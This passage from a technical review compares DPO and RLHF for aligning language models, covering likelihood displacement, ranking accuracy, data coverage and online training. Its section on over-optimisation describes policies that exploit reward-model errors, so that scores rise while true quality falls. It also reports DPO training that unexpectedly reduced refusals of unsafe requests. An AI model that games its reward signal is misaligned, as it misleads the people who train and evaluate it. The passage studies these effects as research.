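$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

and predict more displacement where it is high. They tested this by running DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. The higher the score, the further the chosen responses fell, and in the subsets with low scores they became more likely. Counting how many edits turn one response into the other, an earlier proposal, did not predict displacement.

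### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The same group then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other answers. If both or neither were refusals, a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

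The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Such a pair works like the pair "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect. The models wrote the answers themselves, so this failure can occur without training on another model's text.

There was no RLHF run for comparison. A reward model fitted to the same pairs might have learned from the mixed ones that refusing is better, and would then have given low scores to harmful answers once the policy began to write them. Offline DPO never scores what the policy currently writes, so those answers would not have changed its training signal.

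But a drop in the likelihood of chosen responses is not always a fault. In the earlier example with three replies, people prefer the plain apology to the excuse 73% of the time, yet its ideal probability falls from 0.5 to 0.36 because a better reply gains probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a more general argument. Suppose developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses until it reproduces their distribution. The average log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference over those responses is then minus a KL divergence, so it is negative for any policy that differs from the reference, including one trained by RLHF.

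Whether displacement harms the model depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses are correct and probability that leaves one of them will usually move to a wrong answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

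### How often do trained models rank the chosen response higher?

Even when $\Delta$ grows as intended, the policy may give the rejected response the higher probability, because $\Delta$ measures only a change from the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

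A model trained with RLHF had the same problem. On one validation set, two DPO models (Zephyr and Tulu 2) ranked 42% of pairs correctly, and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, ranked 40% correctly. These scores are low partly because people often choose the longer response, and longer responses have lower probabilities. But averaging the probabilities per token raised the three models' scores to only 53% or 54%.

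Chen and colleagues also calculated how well each model would do if training had reached the exact optimum, which is the same for both methods:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_w|x)}{\pi^\star(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer the chosen response. For these three models, the ideal accuracy was 97% to 99% at the median value of $\beta$. These figures probably overstate the shortfall, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a few raters as if almost everyone would agree.

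Their training runs show how the gap arises. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but most of the improvement came from widening margins on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings.

Correcting a ranking can require an extremely low loss. If the reference policy's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by $c$, the ranking is correct only once the loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 3$, this is 0.55, not far below the starting value of 0.69. With $c = 47$, which is not unusual for long responses, it is 0.009. A loss that low corresponds to a predicted 99% chance that people choose the better response. If only 73% of people would choose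 it, the policy that optimizes the RLHF objective still ranks the pair incorrectly.

Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

### When one response always wins

A policy can also fit the comparisons too closely. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses of which people always prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. In the ideal policy, the odds of the losing response against the preferred one are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$. An infinite gap makes this factor zero, so the policy never produces the losing response,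 no matter how large the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is.

Unanimous preferences may be rare among people, but they are common in datasets. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and most datasets record only one choice per pair. In a small simulation with three responses and one recorded comparison per pair, one response won both of its comparisons. DPO gave that response almost all the probability at every value of $\beta$ tested.

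The argument applies equally to RLHF if its reward model fits the same data perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so that it underfits and the reward gaps it learns stay finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. For example, if the fitted gap is 3, the second stage multiplies the winner's odds by 20 with $\beta = 1$ but by less than 3 with $\beta = 3$. DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy itself would have to underfit. Stopping training early limits how far the policy moves, but that distance then depends partly on the stopping point, when $\beta$ is supposed to control it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper contains no RLHF experiment to test it.

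Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), the method Tang and colleagues used in their comparison of online and offline training. Instead of a reward, IPO maximises the average chance that the policy's response beats one drawn from the dataset's source, minus the KL penalty. This chance cannot exceed 1, so a unanimous comparison no longer overwhelms the penalty. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, the loss for each pair becomes a squared error:

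$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO can always lower its loss by increasing $\Delta$, whereas IPO sets a target for $\Delta$ and penalises overshooting it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one should grow 148-fold and then stop. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO's solution gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

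### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a poor reference policy makes the two methods no longer equivalent. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's ideal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than its rejected counterpart. If true, this would be a serious restriction, because policies often rank pairs wrongly.

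A single pair is enough to test the claim. Let the true reward gap be 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, and let the reference policy's log-ratio of chosen to rejected be −3, so that it writes the rejected response 20 times as often. RLHF's ideal policy adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$, which gives

$$-3 + \frac{1}{0.5} = -1$$

The rejected response remains 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, so the condition fails. For DPO, a gap of 1 means that people pick the better response 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy predicts that same rate, which requires $\beta\Delta = 1$, so $\Delta = 2$. The log-ratio is again $-3 + 2 = -1$, so both methods leave the rejected response more likely by the same factor.

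The theorem goes wrong because the two halves of its proof assume different data. The half that shows the methods agree assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, while the half that shows they disagree assumes that every label favours the same response, so the DPO loss can always fall further. In the example, raising the log-ratio from −1 to 0 would lower the loss from 0.31 to 0.20 if all labels agreed. Because 27% of the labels favour the other response, the change instead raises the average loss from 0.58 to 0.60. If all labels agreed, a reward model fitted to them would also have an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved that the two methods have the same optimum whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, whichever response the reference policy favours.

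The claim might still hold for training dynamics, since Yang and colleagues also argue that a badly wrong reference makes DPO's gradient small, which traps the policy among wrong rankings. But the gradient's weight is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and $\Delta$ is zero at the start, so the weight starts at one half whatever the reference and shrinks as training proceeds. In the example, it would be 0.18 by the time the two responses were equally likely. If the reference log-ratio were −47 with $\beta = 0.1$, it would be 0.009 at that point. This slowdown fits the low rate of corrected rankings that Chen and colleagues observed, but it does not distinguish DPO's objective from RLHF's. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that RLHF would prefer the rejected response too.

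They report that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model. However, the rewards used to calculate this differ by only about 0.02 on average, which in the Bradley-Terry model would mean that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. The rewards are probably not on the right scale, so the 45.5% mostly reflects how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

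Their variant, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from $\beta\Delta$ inside the loss, so the chosen response has to gain more before the loss becomes small. The margin is larger for responses with low probability under the reference policy. The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct on two chat benchmarks. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy.

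| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO is small on the first benchmark and larger on the second. The lead grew when the researchers deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the dataset for this, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%, as scored by a different judge.

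The reason for the gain is less clear. One control run replaced every negative reference log-ratio with zero, which removes the supposed flaw. That run scored 23.9%, while CPO scored 34.0% under the same judge and with an unspoiled reference, so something else about the margin must help. CPO also deliberately aims beyond the RLHF optimum, and none of the experiments included RLHF, so CPO's success isn't evidence that RLHF would have beaten DPO.

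### What small changes to the loss can repair

The wrong rankings that remain at the optimum come from the KL-regularised objective, which DPO shares with RLHF, so a lower $\beta$ or a better reference policy helps both methods. The logistic loss makes $\Delta$ grow without limit on unanimous pairs. IPO prevents this growth, but its results in the table suggest that the growth did little damage to DPO there.

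Displacement is more specific to DPO, and several additions to the loss reduce it. The simplest is a supervised term that rewards giving the chosen response a high probability. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, this term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further, without changing the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found little decline in the probability of chosen responses with a supervised term, but did not test training without one.

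Other fixes weaken the downward push. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance, which in effect gives each response its own $\beta$. If a chosen response falls to half its reference probability, its $\beta$ doubles, which counteracts a further fall. Their method performed about as well as DPO on the benchmarks they used. *ACPO* (2026) treats the two responses asymmetrically in models that handle images and text. With standard DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then sank back to about 2, while that of the rejected ones fell to −25, so nearly all of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. With the asymmetric constraint, the chosen reward levelled off at a higher value.

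IPO does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with that loss too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability is from its value under the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an extreme case with three responses, where the data compare only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, even if it gives most of its probability to the third response, which the reference policy never produces. Such a policy has infinite KL divergence from the reference.

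A supervised term would rule out that policy, because it keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling. But it doesn't show which unrecorded responses are harmful, and the recorded responses are a tiny share of what a real model can write. Some failures also occur even when the loss is minimised exactly, as in the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the best reply lost probability.

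## How far can each method move from its data before quality falls?

Coverage is how well the judged responses represent those the trained policy may produce. As the policy moves towards responses unlike the judged ones, RLHF relies on the reward model to extrapolate, while DPO relies on the policy itself.

If the compared responses came from the reference policy, the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ measures coverage for a single response. A ratio of 90 means the trained policy is 90 times as likely as the reference policy to produce that response.

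### A response that nobody judged

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The dataset compares only the first two, and everyone prefers the first. The table shows two policies that training might produce, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | First response | Second response | Third response (never judged) | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 |
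| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.49 | 3.88 |

Policy B has the lower loss because it makes the first response 100 times as likely as the second, while policy A makes it only ten times as likely. But policy B generates the third response, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time.

Disagreement among labellers would stop the ratio from growing, but it would not determine how much probability other responses get. If 56% of labellers preferred the first response, the loss would be lowest when that response is ten times as likely as the second. Policy A meets this condition, and so does a policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89.

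The KL penalty in RLHF would reflect the shift. Nine in ten of policy B's own samples would be the third response, each with a log-ratio of $\log(0.899/0.01) \approx 4.5$, so policy B's penalty is ten times policy A's. Offline DPO never calculates a log-ratio for the third response.

An error in the reward model can outweigh even a large penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, policy B's penalty is 0.39, so RLHF would end near policy B if the reward model mistakenly scored the third response 0.6 higher than the first.

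In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct a more extreme version, in which the reference policy gives the third response zero probability and the other two 50% each. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 then minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the ideal RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero. They conclude that the policies PPO can find are a strict subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

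Half of this result follows from the equivalence derived earlier, so DPO can inherit every mistake that PPO exploits in a best-fitting reward model. The other half, that DPO has extra solutions, requires some response to have zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the ideal RLHF policy for its own implicit reward. The practical question is whether a trained reward model would ever assign the same scores as that implicit reward.

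Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model gave high scores to some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, with its KL penalty, kept such responses rare and learned the best response to each prompt.

The group that ran large benchmark comparisons of DPO and RLHF also tested how a mismatch between the reference policy and the data affects DPO. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. When the reference policy had been trained only on general instructions, 55% of the resulting model's answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned the reference policy on the dataset's safe responses, 72% were safe. The better match probably helped, but the extra fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly.

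### How much coverage does each method need?

*The Importance of Online Data* turns the three-response argument into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For DPO this is the implicit reward, and for RLHF it is the reward model's score. Measured by true reward minus the KL penalty, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most of order

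$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{local}}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

$C_{\text{global}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ that any policy in the class reaches on any response. $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so it is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$ and may be much smaller. If $C_{\text{global}}$ is infinite, DPO has no guarantee, because some policy fits the data equally well but has an infinite KL penalty.

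RLHF needs only local coverage because it cannot move arbitrarily far. Suppose that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The RLHF policy does at least as well as the reference on the RLHF objective, so its gain in score must cover its KL penalty. That gain is at most $2R$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, so a bound of this kind is realistic. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

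Both constants can be very large for a language model. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{470}$ for an unrestricted policy. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF can reach a KL divergence of 20, which allows a policy to give half its probability to a response that the reference writes about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. The theorem therefore shows a real difference in the guarantees but gives little indication of how often training goes wrong. Even full coverage does not protect DPO when the network cannot represent accurate rewards, as the three-reply example with one parameter showed.

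Models do better than these constants suggest because they generalise from one response to another. A simulation in *The Importance of Online Data* described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers and drew 10,000 comparisons from only 50 of them. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method made the best response more likely, although it was not among the 50, while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own independent score, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

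### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

The missing penalty may be the problem, so the same paper proposes hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses sampled from the policy. Nobody labels these responses and no reward model scores them, so HyPO tests one use of fresh samples without a separate judge.

The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge of win rate.

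| Policy | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. On Llama 3 8B, with only the last four layers trained, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

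On the summarisation task, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had in earlier work. DPO's lack of control over its own outputs therefore seems to explain only part of its shortfall. As a further explanation, the paper suggests that reward models may generalise better, which fits the findings of Swamy and colleagues on the same task.

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

RLHF can also fail away from its data, because the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

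*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the first systematic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. With labels from the simulated annotator described earlier, the researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them with PPO. In most runs they set the KL penalty to zero. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed the curve

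$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The curve rises, peaks and then falls. According to the formula, the policy has lost its entire gain once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The constant $a$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but $b$ was smaller for larger ones, so their peak is higher and comes at a larger KL divergence. More comparisons also raised the true score, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

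Adding a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy moved less far, but its true score at a given distance was no better. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty keeps the policy from drifting without limit during RLHF but does not steer it toward better responses.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its output also peaks and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a relative of DPO with a different loss), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

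For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The formula from the reward-model study fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

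Neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy indicated which models wrote better summaries. Larger models were better on both counts under IPO, but among models of the same size, accuracy had no visible relation to win rate. A developer who tracked only loss and accuracy would not notice when summary quality peaked and began to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for simple features that the models might be exploiting. Response length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smaller models than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the peak, so length cannot be the only cause of the fall in quality.

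They attribute the decline to the comparisons leaving the probabilities of most responses unconstrained, as in the three-response example. In a toy task with one recorded comparison between two sequences of choices, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The study had no RLHF runs, so it shows that DPO over-optimises but not whether DPO does so sooner than RLHF.

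### DPO and GRPO on the same comparisons

He et al. compared the two methods directly on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and varied the strength of the regularisation. For RLHF, they used GRPO with a reward model trained from the same base model. GPT-5.2 judged each policy's answers against those of the fine-tuned starting model.

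In these runs, as mentioned earlier, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell while its accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising. With GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. He et al. attribute DPO's lead at small KL divergences to its direct use of human labels.

The GRPO result does not show that RLHF avoids over-optimisation, since quality may peak beyond the range tested. In a related sweep, policies trained with online methods eventually matched fewer than half of the human choices on unseen pairs. This may be a sign that the policies exploited errors in the reward model, but the DPO runs had already shown that agreement with recorded choices is a poor guide to the quality of new text.

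Ultra-DPO, their combined method, keeps the DPO loss on human comparisons and adds a reinforcement learning term on fresh samples. The gradient of the added term is

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

Here $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward, $\beta_2$ weights the KL penalty on fresh samples, and $\lambda$ weights the whole term. The term pushes the policy further in the direction it has already taken when $\beta_1$ is larger, and pulls it back towards the reference when $\beta_2$ is larger.

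The table gives the main results. The reward score comes from a separate model not used in training. For AlpacaEval 2, the models were trained on UltraFeedback, and the win rates are length-corrected and also measured against the starting model. The compute figure is for HH-RLHF and includes the reward model.

| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF reward score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GPU-hours |
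|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% | 18.7 |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% | 58.1 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% | 30.6 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 | 77.9% | 27.9 |

Ultra-DPO did best on every measure of quality. Trained on half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, it had a higher win rate than any of the other methods trained on all of them. On a third dataset, HelpSteer3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting model 69.3% of the time after training with Ultra-DPO, 65.8% with DPO and 62.6% with GRPO.

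These gains came with $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so Ultra-DPO pushes the policy away from the reference, whereas HyPO pulls it back. Both may have helped because they started from different points. The DPO policies in the HyPO experiments had probably moved too far, with KL divergences of 45 to 69 on summaries of at most 53 tokens. A tuned DPO policy from He and colleagues had a KL divergence of only 17 on responses of up to 256 tokens, compared with 47 for Ultra-DPO, so it may have had room to move further.

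Its extra signal is weak. When two new responses were sampled for a prompt, the implicit reward matched GPT-5.2's choice of the better one 60% of the time early in training and 55% at the end. The signal's weight, $\lambda$, must therefore be small. Training was stable at $\lambda = 0.03$. At 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

### A stronger penalty for rare responses

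Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace over-optimisation to the KL penalty itself, which both methods use. Suppose a learned reward has error $e(x,y)$. Its average error under a new policy is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

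$C^{\pi}$ is the average coverage ratio over the policy's own responses. Up to constants, it equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the three-response example, $C^{\pi}$ is 1.7 for policy A and 81 for policy B. If the typical error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.13 under policy A but can be as much as 0.9 under policy B.

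KL divergence understates this risk because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. If the reference policy wrote the third response once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred, policy B's KL divergence would rise from 3.9 to 12, and its $C^{\pi}$ from 81 to about 800,000.

The proposed repair, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one expression in the DPO loss. With $\rho$ as the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, it replaces $\log \rho$ with

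$$\rho + \log \rho$$

This corresponds to an objective with both a chi-squared and a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. With both penalties, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons, the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most order $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$, ignoring factors for the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. With enough comparisons, it therefore performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, or better, even if they cover other policies poorly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The stronger penalty gives RLHF a guarantee similar to the one Huang and colleagues prove, so the KL penalty's weakness is no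 reason to prefer either method.

The new loss still does not evaluate unrecorded responses, so the proof also needs to assume that no policy in the class implies implausibly large differences in reward. Under the new formula, policy B implies that the third response is better than the first by 9.6, which is impossible if rewards span a range of 1, while DPO's formula implies a difference of only 0.6, which is within that range. In practice, the algorithm clips these differences only on recorded pairs. The best value of $\beta$ also depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which developers do not know.

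Another assumption is that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this is often false. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data, then combines them by essentially using the lowest probability any of them gives each response. If one policy favours an unusual response and another doesn't, the combined policy will still rarely produce it.

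PEPO's guarantee holds even when the source of the responses is unknown, but the proof treats every prompt and response separately, whereas language models generalise across them. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. It needs several sets of trained parameters to write each response, so it is less simple than DPO.

### Is the peak a limit of the loss, the data or the settings?

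A DPO run's settings largely determine whether its quality falls after peaking. In the run that He and colleagues used to compare computing costs, a tuned DPO policy's win rate fell only from a peak of 84.7% to 84.4% by the end. Loss and accuracy do not show where the peak is, so to find good settings, developers have to generate text at several points in training and have a person or an automated judge evaluate it. This takes much less computing than reinforcement learning.

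The peak quality a method reaches does not depend on the data alone. HyPO and Ultra-DPO both reached higher win rates than DPO from the same human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an algorithm that accounts for its uncertainty can use limited data better than DPO does. But changing the loss cannot supply human judgements about responses unlike any in the comparisons.

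The DPO loss is therefore part of the cause, because it places no direct limit on responses outside its training data. DPO's peak quality is still not necessarily lower than RLHF's, since errors in the reward model can reduce RLHF's quality too. On HH-RLHF, GPT-5.2 ranked DPO above GRPO and the separate reward model ranked GRPO above DPO, so the ranking depended on the judge.

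## Does collecting new comparisons during training close the gap?

In online DPO, a judge compares the policy's latest responses during training, and the policy learns from those new comparisons. If the judge is a reward model, the method differs from RLHF only in using the DPO loss instead of a reinforcement learning optimiser. So if online DPO performs as well as RLHF, the loss is probably not the reason offline DPO does worse.

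### The algorithm

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version that uses a large language model as the judge and takes one gradient step on each judged pair before the policy writes the next. The gradient step treats the responses as fixed text, so it leaves out how changing the policy's parameters would change what the policy writes. RLHF's gradient comes entirely from that effect.

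Versions also differ in how often they refresh the model that writes the responses. Fully online DPO refreshes it after every update, and semi-online DPO after every few updates. Iterative DPO works in a few large rounds, each with a new batch of responses.

### Fresh samples with the same judge

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only this refresh rate in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, and added GRPO for comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. Each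 task used the same judge throughout, so any difference between offline and online DPO comes from the age of the samples.

The first two columns of results give accuracy on mathematics problems. The other two give scores on chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
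| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on three of the four tests and about three quarters of it on Arena-Hard. When an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, online DPO also beat GRPO on Arena-Hard, by 60.1 to 55.0. Fresh samples helped more with chat than with mathematics. Offline DPO achieved over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, but only about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval 2.

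Changing the loss made little difference once the samples were generated during training. On the mathematics task, Lanchantin and colleagues added the GRPO loss to a version of the DPO loss that used every pair of correct and incorrect answers, and saw no substantial change. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses did not help either. The probability of those responses had not fallen much without it, so the displacement that can harm offline DPO was not a serious problem here.

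This is the clearest evidence that the DPO loss can match a reinforcement learning optimiser, though it comes from a single starting model. It does not show how well either method can learn from a fixed set of human comparisons, because the judge for the chat tasks was a ready-made reward model trained on other data.

### Why old responses teach less

An online run also includes many more kinds of response than an offline one, which might explain its advantage. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair and label from an online run, shuffling them, and training a new policy on them offline, with the same starting model and the same IPO loss.

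On three of four datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, it came close to the online result. The shuffled data contained both variety and the judge's labels, so these alone do not explain most of the gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the good results of semi-online DPO.

Using better responses in the offline data did not help much either. Tang and colleagues built another offline dataset by having the simulated annotator label pairs of responses from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate. A policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. Comparisons seem most useful when they involve responses the policy is currently likely to write.

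They tested three further explanations for the gap:

- **Accuracy as a judge.** Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses.
- **The pairwise loss.** The gap remained on most datasets when they replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winning response. With that loss, however, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.
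- **The size of the policy.** Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

The result for the imitation loss suggests that pairwise losses are unusually sensitive to the order of the data. This may be because they keep lowering the probability of rejected responses that the policy has already stopped producing, which can shift probability to other responses unpredictably. If so, the pairwise loss contributes to the problem with old data, even though it works well on fresh data.

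### When fresh samples make no difference

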